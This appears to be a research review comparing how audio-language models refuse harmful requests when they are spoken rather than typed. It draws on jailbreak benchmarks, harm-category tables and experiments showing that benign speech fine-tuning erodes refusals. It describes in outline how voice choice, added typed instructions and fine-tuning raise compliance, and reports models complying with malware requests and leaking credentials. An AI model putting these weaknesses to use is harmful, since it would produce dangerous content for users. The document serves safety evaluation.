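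This makes modest drops in VoiceBench-style results hard to interpret. It doesn't cast much doubt on LLaMA-Omni's 87-point drop, since JALMBench also found a very large gap using a judge that looked for harmful content.

### Aloufi's inconsistency scores

Aloufi and colleagues found that both models they tested, Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, were less safe with spoken requests than with typed ones. They took 1,400 requests from CoSafe, a safety benchmark for text models, with 100 in each of 14 categories, and had one synthetic voice read them. The rates below, in percent, are for spoken requests that the model appeared to understand.

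| Model | Explicit refusal | Harmless answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 46.2 | 41.9 | 11.4 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 50.0 | 39.6 | 9.9 |

The comprehension filter probably made little difference. The percentages for each category correspond to whole numbers of answers, which suggests that about 91% of Qwen2-Audio's answers and 96% of Phi-4-multimodal's passed the filter. If none of the rejected answers was harmful, Qwen2-Audio's unfiltered compliance rate would be about 10.4%.

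Aloufi's group tested typed requests as well but gives only the inconsistency scores, about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-multimodal. What these mean in points depends on the missing formula. If the score is the relative rise in compliance, Qwen2-Audio's typed rate would be

$$T = \frac{11.4}{1 + 0.31} \approx 8.7$$

Under the first interpretation, the gap between spoken and typed requests would be 2.7 points for Qwen2-Audio and 1.8 points for Phi-4-multimodal. If the score is instead the relative fall in refusals, Qwen2-Audio would have refused about 67% of the typed requests, and its refusal rate would have been 21 points lower for spoken ones. For Phi-4-multimodal the drop would be 14 points. The first interpretation fits the other results for Qwen2-Audio much better, though that doesn't prove it is right.

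### What a spoken rate shows without a typed one

Two other studies tested newer models only with speech, so they measure a level of safety and not a gap. A low spoken compliance rate is still informative, because a typed rate can't be below zero:

$$S - T \le S$$

The gap is the spoken compliance rate minus the typed rate, so it can't be larger than the spoken rate. A model that complies with 2% of spoken requests has a gap of at most 2 points. At 20%, the gap could be as large as 20 points, but the model could also comply with typed requests just as often, or more often.

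Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested ten open models. Several of these researchers also worked on the earlier study of emotional voices. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench as speech alone, and 100 harmless requests from the same benchmark. They used gpt-oss-safeguard-20b to judge the answers, counting an answer as compliance only if it contained concrete or directly requested harmful content. Its labels agreed well with those of human raters (kappa 0.86), although most of the answers the raters checked came from attacks.

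| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 6% |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 19% | 1% |
| MiDashengLM-7B | 13% | 5% |
| MOSS-Audio-8B | 7% | 12% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 6% | 10% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2% | 24% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1% | 18% |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 1% | 56% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat-8B | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0% | 25% |

On average, the models comply with 7.1% of the spoken requests. Half of them comply with 2% or less, so on these 100 requests their spoken rate can be at most 2 points above their typed rate. Audio Flamingo 3, Voxtral-Small and MiDashengLM could each have a gap above 10 points, but they might comply with typed requests just as often.

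The last column shows that the five models that complied least also refused harmless requests most often. Some of the low compliance rates may therefore come more from a general tendency to refuse than from recognising harm in speech. MOSS-Audio-4B, for example, had a compliance rate of 1% but refused more than half of the harmless requests.

Foo and Lee report refusal rates for spoken requests because their experiments on internal activations needed models that refused often enough. Qwen2.5-Omni refused 100% of the requests, DeSTA2.5 87%, Ultravox 83%, Audio Flamingo 3 68% and Voxtral-Mini 60%. They excluded LLaMA-Omni because it refused almost none, which agrees with the VoiceBench result from a different laboratory.

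These rates seem to come from 60 requests per model, since Foo and Lee mention that Audio Flamingo 3 refused 41 prompts, and 41 out of 60 is 68%. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval for Voxtral-Mini would run from about 47% to 71%, and Qwen2.5-Omni's true rate could be as low as 94% despite its perfect score. A larger sample probably wouldn't change which models rank best and worst, but it could reverse the order of DeSTA2.5 and Ultravox.

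Voxtral-Mini failed to refuse 40% of Foo and Lee's requests but complied with only 6% of Feng and colleagues' requests. The two sets of requests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but many of the model's answers probably fell between a refusal and real help.

VoiceBench now has results for 40 systems, but only spoken refusal rates for the newer ones. Kimi-Audio, Phi-4-multimodal and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni used a refusal phrase for all 520 requests. VITA-1.5 did so for 97.7%, up from 26.7% for VITA-1.0. Only eight systems refused less than 70% of the requests, and all of them came out in 2024 or early 2025. They are LLaMA-Omni, VITA-1.0 and both Mini-Omni models from the first round, plus Moshi (44.2%), Ichigo (57.5%), Lyra-Base (59.6%) and Step-Audio (69.6%).

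A high refusal rate on one test may not hold on another. Phi-4-multimodal refused every AdvBench request but explicitly refused only half of the CoSafe requests that Aloufi's group used. Ultravox v0.4.1 refused 98.5% of requests in VoiceBench but 83% in Foo and Lee's test, even though about 85% of Foo and Lee's full set also came from AdvBench. That difference is too large to be due to chance. The choice of requests, the synthetic voice and the scoring of refusals could all have contributed.

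### Qwen2-Audio's compliance rate, from 2% to 57%

Qwen2-Audio appears in more of these studies than any other model, and its published results for spoken English requests range from 1.9% to 56.7%. The table lists these results in percent.

| Study | Requests | What counts | Typed | Spoken | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, with typed instruction | 350 from FigStep | harmful at least once in five attempts (Llama Guard 3) | 28.5 | 56.7 | +28.2 |
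| Yang and colleagues, with typed instruction | same | share of all attempts | 10.9 | 28.1 | +17.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, no instruction | same | share of all attempts | 6.6 | 10.1 | +3.5 |
| Aloufi and colleagues | 1,400 from CoSafe | unsafe level, understood requests only | not given | 11.4 | unknown |
| Peng and colleagues | 246 from four benchmarks | 4 or 5 out of 5 (GPT-4o) | 6.9 | 7.3 | +0.4 |
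| Chen and colleagues (VoiceBench) | 520 from AdvBench | no refusal phrase | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Roh and colleagues | 520 from AdvBench | harmful (Llama Guard 3) | about 1 | 1.9 | about +1 |

Most of the spread in rates comes from differences in method rather than disagreement about the model. Counting every attempt separately and removing the typed instruction lower the highest rate from 56.7% to 10.1%, which accounts for about 47 of the 55 points between the highest and lowest rates. The same two changes narrow the gap between spoken and typed requests by about 25 points, 11 from the counting and nearly 14 from removing the instruction.

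The remaining spread, from 1.9% to 11.4% for requests spoken without an instruction, probably comes mostly from differences in the requests themselves. AdvBench consists largely of blunt demands that a safety-trained model can easily recognise, while CoSafe's requests are much milder. The examples in the judge's instructions from Aloufi's group include a question about how to punish a cat for biting and a request for insults about a man's hairstyle. A model may well answer requests like these, and a strict judge may mark some of the answers as unsafe. That would explain why Qwen2-Audio explicitly refused only 46% of the CoSafe requests but nearly 97% of those in AdvBench.

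The two AdvBench studies judged answers differently, which may explain their different counts. In VoiceBench, 17 of 520 spoken requests got an answer without a refusal phrase, while Roh and colleagues found about 10 harmful answers to the same set. Some of the 17 answers may have been harmless, though different recordings could also account for the difference.

VoiceBench found a gap of exactly zero, with 17 typed and 17 spoken requests getting no refusal phrase. That result is less precise than it looks because the 17 requests may not be the same in both formats.

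Changing the voice could shift results by as much as the remaining differences between some of these studies. In JALMBench, Qwen2-Audio gave about twice as many harmful answers with two other Google voices as with the default. For plain spoken English without an instruction, the best summary of the results with a typed control is a gap of zero to 4 points, though some voices can widen it.

### How far the gap has narrowed

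The gap has almost disappeared for plain requests in clear speech, at least in the newer open models tested with both typed and spoken requests. In VoxSafeBench, the gap is within 2 points of zero for Kimi-Audio, MiMo-Audio and Qwen3-Omni. In *The Alignment Curse*, the open models' harm scores are only 0.01 to 0.04 higher for speech than for text, and neither study found a gap like LLaMA-Omni's.

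DiVA and Qwen2-Audio had little or no gap in 2024, so the older models did not all have a serious problem that developers later fixed. The main change since 2024 is that very bad cases no longer turn up among the models researchers test, partly because of which models they choose. Wang and colleagues picked models with strong audio understanding, and the omni-model study concentrated on models from technology companies. In 2024, VoiceBench included small research models such as Mini-Omni, whose backbone has only half a billion parameters. A similar small model released in 2026 might do just as badly, but it would not be in these samples.

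Comparing models within one family avoids most of this selection problem. In JALMBench, VITA-1.0 has a large gap and VITA-1.5 has almost none. The typed rate did not change, so the gap closed because VITA-1.5 does better on spoken requests. But VITA-1.5 also has a different backbone, so the improvement can't be attributed to better audio training alone.

Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral-Small are the most important unresolved cases. They complied with about a fifth of the spoken requests that Feng and colleagues gave them, which is a safety problem whether or not speech is the cause. Running the same 100 requests as text would show whether they refuse typed requests more often. MiniCPM-o-2.6 does have a gap, but it becomes large only when the speaker sounds very angry.

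The newer studies also leave out the condition that produced the largest gap for Qwen2-Audio, a spoken request accompanied by a typed demand for detailed steps. Feng and colleagues used speech alone, and neither Wang's group nor the omni-model researchers describe adding such a demand to their plain spoken requests. It is still unknown whether Qwen3-Omni or Kimi-Audio would stay near zero with that demand added, though testing this would take little work.

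## Which kinds of harmful request lose the most refusals when spoken?

Nobody can yet rank kinds of harmful request by how many refusals they lose when spoken. Four research groups sorted plain requests into categories and gave each one to models in both typed and spoken form, but none published both refusal rates for each category. Any results they give by category are for speech alone.

A high rate of harmful answers to spoken requests may reflect a high rate for typed ones. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio gave a harmful answer to 81% of spoken malware questions and 43% of spoken privacy questions. If its typed rates had been 65% and 8% (both invented), the gap would be 16 points for malware and 35 for privacy, even though malware had the higher spoken rate.

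### Malware scores highest and adult content lowest

Yang and colleagues report results for spoken questions in seven categories of 50 questions each. The table shows the percentage of questions in each category that got at least one harmful answer in five attempts. Every recording came with the typed request for detailed steps.

| Category | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio | SALMONN-7B | SALMONN-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
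| Malware | 98.0 | 80.7 | 85.3 | 87.3 |
| Physical harm | 96.7 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 87.3 |
| Fraud | 91.3 | 58.0 | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| Illegal activity | 78.7 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
| Hate speech | 74.0 | 42.7 | 75.3 | 66.0 |
| Privacy violation | 67.3 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 63.3 |
| Adult content | 34.7 | 33.3 | 28.7 | 26.7 |

The categories rank in much the same order for all four models. The rank correlation between pairs of models ranges from 0.68 to 0.99 and averages 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

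This agreement is a reason not to read the table as a ranking of lost refusals. Speech raises Qwen-Audio's overall rate by 33 points and SALMONN-13B's by only 5, yet their rankings are the most similar of any pair. Since the order is similar whether speech has a large effect or almost none, it probably comes mainly from the questions and the judge, and the typed rates might well have the same order.

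The low score for adult content looks like an example of this. One sample question is about producing adult content for commercial purposes, which is legal in many countries. Llama Guard 3 could reasonably classify ordinary advice about running such a business as safe. The SALMONN models, whose Vicuna backbones had no safety training, also score below 30% here, so special caution about sex is an unlikely explanation. Category rates for the text-only backbones would help settle the point, but the paper doesn't give them.

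The SALMONN-13B results also contain an error. For the other three models, the seven category rates average exactly to the overall rate in the main results. For SALMONN-13B, they average 69.5%, but the overall rate is listed as 75.3%. If one category rate is a misprint, it must be the one for adult content, because adding the missing 41 points to any other would take it above 100%. The adult content rate would then be 67.3%, no longer the model's lowest. If the overall rate is wrong instead, SALMONN-13B's gap shrinks from 5 points to slightly below zero.

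With 50 questions per category, the 95% margin of error is about ±14 points for a refusal rate near 50% and ±11 points for one near 80%. The rates for malware and physical harm are therefore too close to tell apart in most of these models. The rate for adult content is clearly lower than the rest in Qwen-Audio and SALMONN-7B, but in Qwen2-Audio the 9-point gap between it and hate speech could be due to chance.

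The spoken rates set some limits on the gaps. Adult content had a spoken rate of 35% in Qwen-Audio, so its gap was at most 35 points, about the same as that model's average. In Qwen2-Audio, even if every typed question with a harmful answer came from the four categories with the highest spoken rates, those four would still have risen by 19 points on average when spoken. The loss of refusals therefore can't be confined to the categories at the bottom of the table.

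### Few refusals can go with few harmful answers

Aloufi and colleagues count refusals separately from harmless answers, and their results show why one rate can't be used in place of the other. Of the 100 spoken requests in each category, between 82 and 100 got an answer that passed the comprehension check. The table gives percentages of those answers, with categories ordered by Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate. Nearly all the remaining answers were harmless but were not refusals.

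| Category | Qwen2-Audio refused | Qwen2-Audio complied | Phi-4 refused | Phi-4 complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 71.0 | 14.0 | 84.8 | 5.1 |
| Terrorism | 65.3 | 12.6 | 67.0 | 13.0 |
| Financial crime | 58.1 | 14.0 | 79.0 | 10.0 |
| Violence | 56.3 | 13.5 | 68.7 | 14.1 |
| Hate speech | 51.2 | 12.2 | 46.9 | 9.4 |
| Drug abuse | 49.4 | 21.3 | 66.3 | 13.3 |
| Non-violent behaviour | 48.9 | 12.2 | 49.5 | 14.1 |
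| Self-harm | 45.6 | 14.4 | 57.4 | 10.6 |
| Sexually explicit | 40.9 | 6.8 | 40.0 | 3.2 |
| Discrimination | 40.7 | 6.6 | 34.0 | 10.6 |
| Child abuse | 33.7 | 7.9 | 40.9 | 10.2 |
| Controversial topics | 31.0 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| Misinformation | 28.4 | 5.7 | 23.9 | 5.4 |
| Animal abuse | 26.5 | 14.3 | 30.9 | 18.6 |

Phi-4 refused only 9 of 89 requests on controversial topics but gave just one harmful answer. Most of the other answers were harmless discussion. Requests about animal abuse also get few refusals, but Phi-4 complied with 18 of those 97, its highest compliance rate in any category.

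In both models, categories with more refusals also tended weakly to have more compliance, with rank correlations of 0.44 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.23 for Phi-4. With only 14 categories, neither correlation is reliably different from zero. If refusals were the main thing preventing harmful answers, the categories with the most refusals would have the least compliance.

A lost refusal is therefore more likely to produce a harmful answer in some categories than in others. Of the 27 privacy requests that Qwen2-Audio did not refuse, 13 got harmful answers, compared with only 4 of the 60 on controversial topics. Suppose speech removed ten refusals from each of these categories. A study that counted only refusals would report the same loss in both, but if the new answers were harmful at the rates above, privacy would gain about five harmful answers and controversial topics fewer than one.

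The two models refuse similar categories most often (a rank correlation of 0.93) but differ more in which categories produce harmful answers (0.56). Aloufi and colleagues suggest that safety training may give some categories more weight than others, naming drug abuse, financial crime and privacy. That could be right, but it would affect typed requests too, so it doesn't predict which categories lose the most refusals when spoken. The requests may also differ in how obviously harmful they are.

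Most of the differences in compliance are small compared with the sampling error. For Qwen2-Audio, the 95% interval is 14% to 31% for drug abuse and 2% to 11% for controversial topics, so those two rates clearly differ. Most other pairs of categories have overlapping intervals. A test of all 14 rates together shows more variation than chance would produce, though only marginally for Qwen2-Audio (p ≈ 0.03). The judge's modest agreement with a human on safety levels adds uncertainty.

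The same table in the paper gives toxicity scores, which are highest for hate speech in both models. Those scores are based on just nine harmful answers from Phi-4 and ten from Qwen2-Audio.

Qwen2-Audio appears in both studies, and sexual content ranks near the bottom in each, even though the studies used different judges. This supports the idea that many sexual requests get answers that aren't harmful. The rest of the order doesn't match well. For Qwen2-Audio, privacy ranks third from the bottom of seven categories in the study by Yang's group but ties for fourth out of 14 here. The categories also differ, because CoSafe, the source of these requests, has no malware category.

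### JALMBench's topic averages come mostly from attacks

Peng and colleagues sorted their 246 requests into seven topics. They report that models complied with hate and harassment requests relatively rarely, 41% of the time on average, and with misinformation requests much more often. For example, a request for a hateful political speech succeeded 18% of the time, while one for a fake news article that could cause panic succeeded 67% of the time. They conclude that models reject openly hateful requests fairly well but are weaker against subtler harms.

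That conclusion may hold for attacks, but the averages reveal almost nothing about plain requests. Each one pools the plain spoken requests with eight attack methods. Across all topics, the plain requests have a rate of 21.5%, and the nine kinds of input average 53.7%. If all nine count equally, the plain requests supply only

$$\frac{21.5}{9 \times 53.7} \approx 4\%$$

of the harmful answers. Raising the plain-request rate for hate by 20 points would move the 41% by only about 2 points. The figures also cover speech alone, so they could not show a gap even without the attacks.

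The categories rank differently for the plain requests in the study by Aloufi's group. Misinformation has one of the lowest compliance rates in both models, and hate speech is close to the average. The studies also used different requests and judges, so the attacks may not explain all of the disagreement. The disagreement is still a good reason not to assume that the ranking from attacks holds for plain requests.

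*Now You Hear Me* (2026) compares typed and spoken success rates by topic, but only for attack prompts. The topics where speech helps the attacker differ between models.

Newer models also differ in which categories they handle worst. In *Safety for Whom?*, Gemini-3-Flash's rate of unsafe answers to spoken questions is 28.2 points below its overall rate for physical harm and 17.2 points above it for psychological harm. Physical harm was among the worst categories for all four of the older models that Yang's group tested. Google's open model Gemma 4 E4B is especially weak on privacy. These rates also cover only spoken requests, so they don't show whether the models would answer typed ones more safely.

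### Credentials and secrets in both forms

Wang and colleagues come closest to comparing typed and spoken requests by kind of harm. They tested two kinds of private information separately from the 20 categories of explicit harm. In the first, users ask the model to repeat, format, check or save credentials, such as account numbers, government identifiers and API keys. In the second, users make requests that would spread personal secrets, such as those about health, relationships or confidential matters at work. The model should decline to restate or pass on the information, and an answer counts as a leak if it contains any of the requested details.

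The table gives leak rates in percent for English and Chinese combined, with clean speech as the spoken form.

| Model | Credentials, typed | Credentials, spoken | Gap in points | Secrets, typed | Secrets, spoken | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 66.8 | 62.9 | −3.9 | 25.1 | 14.4 | −10.7 |
| MiMo-Audio | 81.2 | 74.9 | −6.3 | 45.3 | 35.3 | −10.0 |
| MiMo-Audio, thinking | 81.5 | 74.9 | −6.6 | 23.4 | 15.7 | −7.7 |
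| Qwen3-Omni | 72.6 | 69.5 | −3.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 67.0 | 61.7 | −5.3 | 26.6 | 31.6 | +5.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash (closed) | 68.5 | 89.8 | +21.3 | 38.8 | 69.2 | +30.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro (closed) | 23.9 | 77.7 | +53.8 | 8.0 | 37.3 | +29.3 |

The effect of speech can depend greatly on the kind of request. Gemini-3-Pro refuses explicitly harmful requests somewhat more often when they are spoken, but its refusals of credential requests fall from 75.9% when typed to 21.1% when spoken. When asked directly, it identified credentials in 73.9% of typed English items and 76.9% of spoken ones, so a failure to recognise the sensitive content doesn't explain the drop.

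In Wang and colleagues' results, all five open variants leak credentials slightly less often when the request is spoken, mostly because they refuse more often rather than because they mishear numbers. The researchers call credentials the clear exception to their finding that refusals of harmful requests carry over to speech, but this is true only of the two Gemini models.

The combined rates hide differences between languages. In English, Kimi-Audio leaks credentials 7 points more often with speech than with text, but in Chinese it leaks them 15 points less often. Gemini-3-Pro's gap for secrets is 12 points in English and 47 in Chinese. With about 200 items of each type per language, chance could explain the open models' smaller differences but not Gemini-3-Pro's large ones.

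A leak in this test doesn't always mean the model complied with a harmful request. Someone who reads out their own card number and asks for it in groups of four digits may just want it formatted that way. The label "privacy" also covers quite different requests in these studies. A sample privacy question from Yang and colleagues is about hiding cameras in someone's home. A model could reliably refuse that question and still repeat an API key.

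### What a real ranking would need

Savoldi and colleagues came close to the right statistical test. They modelled the odds of an unsafe or controversial answer using the form of the input, the type of risk, the language and the model. Text alone had the lowest odds, 0.38 times those of the reference form. Accounting for the type of risk makes this a fairer estimate of the average effect of speech, but it doesn't show whether that effect is larger for some risks. For that, the model would need one more term:

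$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{form}} + \gamma_{\text{risk}} + \delta_{\text{form, risk}} + \cdots$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a harmful answer, $\alpha$ sets the baseline, $\beta$ is the effect of the input form, and $\gamma$ raises or lowers the rate for each kind of risk in every form. Only $\delta$ measures the extra effect of speech on a particular kind of risk. Savoldi and colleagues report interactions between input form and language, and between input form and model, but not between input form and kind of risk.

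A small overall gap doesn't rule out a large one in a single category. Kimi-Audio failed to refuse only 1.5% of the clean spoken English requests in VoxSafeBench. In the extreme case where the 20 categories were equal in size and all of those failures fell in one, that category's failure rate would be 30%.

Sample size is the other obstacle. The table below assumes one typed and one spoken verdict per request. The third column gives the smallest gap that could be significant at the 5% level, which requires six requests to change outcome, all in the same direction. The last column gives the 95% margin for the difference between two categories' gaps, assuming that a fifth of the requests change outcome and each gap is about 10 points.

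| Study | Requests per category | Smallest significant gap | Margin for comparing two gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | about 35 | 17 points | ±20 points |
| Yang and colleagues | 50 | 12 points | ±17 points |
| Aloufi and colleagues | 100 | 6 points | ±12 points |
| Wang and colleagues, English | about 218 if evenly split | 3 points | ±8 points |

With 35 requests per topic, a 15-point difference between two categories' gaps would not show up reliably, but it could be detected in the two larger sets. For newer models, where speech changes few answers, the margins would be narrower than the table suggests. All four groups ran both typed and spoken versions, so they could calculate each category's gap from the answers they already have.

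## Why does refusal carry over to speech in some models and not in others?

LLaMA-Omni, Ultravox v0.4.1 and DeSTA2.5-Audio all use an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model as their backbone. Yet in Foo and Lee's tests, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 refused most spoken harmful requests and LLaMA-Omni refused almost none. Whether refusal carries over must therefore depend on something besides the backbone's original safety training. Researchers have looked for the cause in the models' internal states, the form in which speech reaches the backbone, and the training that joins the speech encoder to the backbone.

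### Maps of harmful and harmless speech

Each layer of the backbone produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each input position. One explanation is that the hidden states for harmful speech differ from those for harmful text and so fall outside the region where the model learned to refuse.

To look for this, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a harmless counterpart to each of their 350 questions. A question about how to manufacture illegal drugs, for example, became one about how to prevent their manufacture. The group took the hidden state at the last position of the last layer and plotted the results with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat map. t-SNE computes a similarity $p_{ij}$ for every pair of hidden states, then arranges the points so that their similarities on the map, $q_{ij}$, match as closely as possible. It does so by minimising

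$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

t-SNE minimizes a sum that grows quickly when two similar states end up far apart on the map, so it mostly keeps near neighbours together. The distances between groups mean much less.

For Qwen-Audio, typed harmful and harmless questions form distinct groups, but the spoken ones are mixed together. For Qwen2-Audio, typed and spoken questions share one large cluster. Within it, a clear boundary separates harmful from harmless text, and a narrower one separates harmful from harmless speech. SALMONN's harmful and harmless questions are mixed throughout, as expected of a backbone with no safety training.

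Peng and colleagues drew similar maps for three of the models in JALMBench. In LLaMA-Omni, harmful and harmless requests are well separated when typed but form a single cluster when spoken. Qwen2-Audio separates harmful from harmless speech, and in GLM-4-Voice the speech and text clusters overlap.

The maps are consistent with the measured gaps, but they may show the result of the missing refusals and not their cause. Harmful and harmless speech are mixed in Qwen-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, which have two of the largest gaps. The hidden state at the last position of the last layer determines the first word of the answer, so the states for two requests will differ if the model is about to refuse one and answer the other, and will be similar if it is about to answer both. LLaMA-Omni's map could look the same whether the adapter lost the information that a request was harmful or the backbone detected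 the harm and answered anyway.

Separation can also come from differences other than harm. In an example from Peng's group, a request for a bomb-making tutorial became one for a papier-mâché volcano tutorial, so the two requests differ in subject as well as safety.

A model may also be able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when its audio encoder mixes them together. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) mapped Whisper's encodings of recordings and found harmful and harmless ones heavily intermingled. Yet Qwen2.5-Omni, which uses a Whisper encoder, gave a harmful answer to only one of 520 spoken AdvBench requests, so its backbone must distinguish them at a later stage.

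Yang's group came closer to an experiment by adding silence or noise to typed questions without changing the wording. The points for the Qwen models jumped to a different part of the map, and compliance changed too. With SALMONN-7B, longer silences moved the points gradually and barely affected compliance. However, each point is an average of the hidden states over the whole input, including the added clip, so adding a clip would move the point even if the hidden states for the words stayed the same.

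### Discrete tokens don't explain the pattern

Peng and colleagues conclude that the form of the speech input determines whether refusal carries over. In their account, discrete speech tokens combined with training on mixed speech and text let refusal carry over, while continuous features prevent it from doing so unless developers explicitly correct for the problem.

Their own measurements give this little support. Of the seven JALMBench models that use continuous features, five have gaps of 3.2 points or less, including Qwen2-Audio, DiVA and Freeze-Omni. Only LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 have large gaps. Two of the three models with discrete tokens, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, have negative gaps, probably because they understand speech poorly, and both often comply with typed harmful requests anyway.

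That leaves GLM-4-Voice as the only real example of refusal carrying over through discrete tokens. If the higher of its two published spoken rates is correct, its gap between typed and spoken requests is larger than in any of the five continuous models. The effect of its tokens also can't be separated from that of its training, since its developers trained the whole backbone on mixed speech and text. Spirit LM had both discrete tokens and mixed training, and it complied with more than half of the typed requests.

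Aloufi and colleagues think that Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal, both continuous models, have different inconsistency scores partly because they join sound to their backbones differently. Comparing the two models can't isolate this effect, because they also differ in backbone and training data. Aloufi and colleagues describe a learned adapter in Qwen2-Audio and a projection in Phi-4-multimodal, but a projection is a simple adapter. *ALAS* (2025), which measures how closely audio models align speech with text, describes Qwen2-Audio as having no learned adapter, though some layer must convert Whisper's 1,280-entry vectors into the 4,096-entry vectors that Qwen-7B uses.

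None of these studies ran a proper test, which would mean training two versions of one model on the same data, one with discrete tokens and one with continuous features.

### What the joining stage teaches

Training explains more of the pattern, starting with whether the backbone ever learned to refuse. SALMONN's gap between typed and spoken refusal rates is near zero because its backbone, Vicuna, rarely refused in the first place, so the small gap is not evidence that the model is safe.

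Freezing the backbone preserves refusals of typed requests because the weights that process text don't change. It doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse spoken requests, because the frozen weights receive vectors that were never part of their safety training. In practice, the frozen models do fairly well. Freeze-Omni has a gap of about 3 points, and DeSTA2.5 refuses most spoken requests. But DeSTA2.5 also receives a speech recogniser's transcript along with the audio features, so it works partly like a cascade.

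The backbone doesn't have to be frozen for refusal to carry over to speech, either. According to *ALAS*, Qwen2-Audio's developers trained the encoder and backbone together during pre-training, and Qwen2.5-Omni's developers did so in two stages. Both models refuse nearly all spoken AdvBench requests when no typed instruction comes with them.

The amount of speech in training doesn't seem to determine whether refusal carries over. *Stream-Omni* (2025), a paper on a later model for speech and images, lists 110,000 hours for VITA-1.5 and 700,000 for GLM-4-Voice. Despite training on more than six times as much speech, GLM-4-Voice doesn't have a clearly smaller gap between typed and spoken refusal rates.

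The responses in the training data probably matter more. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA-Omni*, describe how they made theirs. They rewrote existing text instructions to suit spoken conversation, then used speech synthesis to produce 200,000 spoken instructions with spoken responses. One of the sources was UltraChat, a public collection of text instructions and responses, as *Stream-Omni* confirms. Fang's group kept the Whisper encoder frozen but trained the adapter and the backbone. For a spoken instruction $S$ with the text response $y_1, \dots, y_M$, the training minimised

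$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log P(y_i \mid S, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response before word $i$. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely to give the response in the dataset. If nearly all of those responses are helpful answers, the model can lower the loss by learning to answer any spoken request. Only examples of refused spoken requests would counteract this. The loss can also be low when the adapter's vectors don't resemble those of typed words, as long as the right answer follows.

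This would explain why LLaMA-Omni refuses nearly all typed AdvBench requests but few spoken ones. The training examples were spoken, so they probably did little to change how the backbone responds to text.

Two explanations remain. The adapter may have learned to produce vectors that don't trigger refusal, or the backbone may have learned to answer any spoken request. Researchers could test this by restoring the original Llama-3.1 weights in LLaMA-Omni while keeping the trained adapter. If the refusals returned, the changes to the backbone would be the cause. If they did not, and the model still understood harmless spoken questions, the adapter would be the likelier cause.

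DiVA's developers used speech recognition data to train it to respond to speech as a text model responds to the transcript, a method called distillation. A model trained this way will copy the text model's refusals along with its answers, which may be why DiVA's refusal rates for spoken and typed requests differ by only 2.4 points. Qwen2-Audio had preference training on audio, which may have included some refusals.

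### Fine-tuning on harmless speech

Roh's group tested directly whether training on harmless speech weakens refusal. They froze the encoders of Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni and fine-tuned the backbones with LoRA on spoken questions and answers. Their main dataset has 6,083 factual questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed, recorded by native speakers from 11 English-speaking regions. After training, they played each model the 520 AdvBench requests in a synthetic voice and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the answers.

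Some versions trained on a random share of the questions. Others trained on the share most similar to harmful requests. To find these, the researchers turned every recording or transcript into an embedding, a vector that summarises it. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the distance from harmless question $b_i$ to the nearest harmful request $h_j$ is

$$d_i = \min_j \,(1 - b_i \cdot h_j)$$

The table gives compliance rates, in percent, on the spoken AdvBench requests. "Closest" means the quarter of the questions with the smallest distances, measured either with the model's own encoder or from transcripts.

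| Model | Before | Random 25% | Random 50% | Random 75% | Closest 25%, own encoder | Closest 25%, transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 32.7 | 58.1 | 87.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 14.8 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 30.1 | 9.4 |

Fine-tuning on about 1,500 harmless questions raised Kimi-Audio's compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 87%. A general loss of ability does not explain the increase, because another fine-tuned version, which complied with 66% of the requests, lost only about 5 points on a reasoning test.

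The size of the effect is hard to estimate. Fine-tuning on a random half of the data lowered Kimi-Audio's compliance, while fine-tuning on a random three quarters raised it sevenfold. When the researchers added café noise to recordings chosen the same way as those behind the 87% result, the fine-tuned model complied with only 1% of requests. Either small changes in the training data have large effects or results vary a lot between runs. Still, compliance rose in eight of the nine random conditions, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear.

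The kind of answer in the fine-tuning data also affects refusal. Fine-tuning on a dataset whose answers include written-out reasoning raised AdvBench compliance by less than a point in Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, so training on speech does not have to weaken refusal.

The most informative test for the spoken-typed gap replaced the recordings with transcripts of the same questions. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on recordings of the closest quarter of questions by transcript raised its compliance with spoken harmful requests from 7.7% to 20.2%, while training it on the text of those questions lowered compliance to 2.1%. Training on 200,000 spoken instructions may have weakened LLaMA-Omni's refusal of spoken requests in the same way, on a larger scale.

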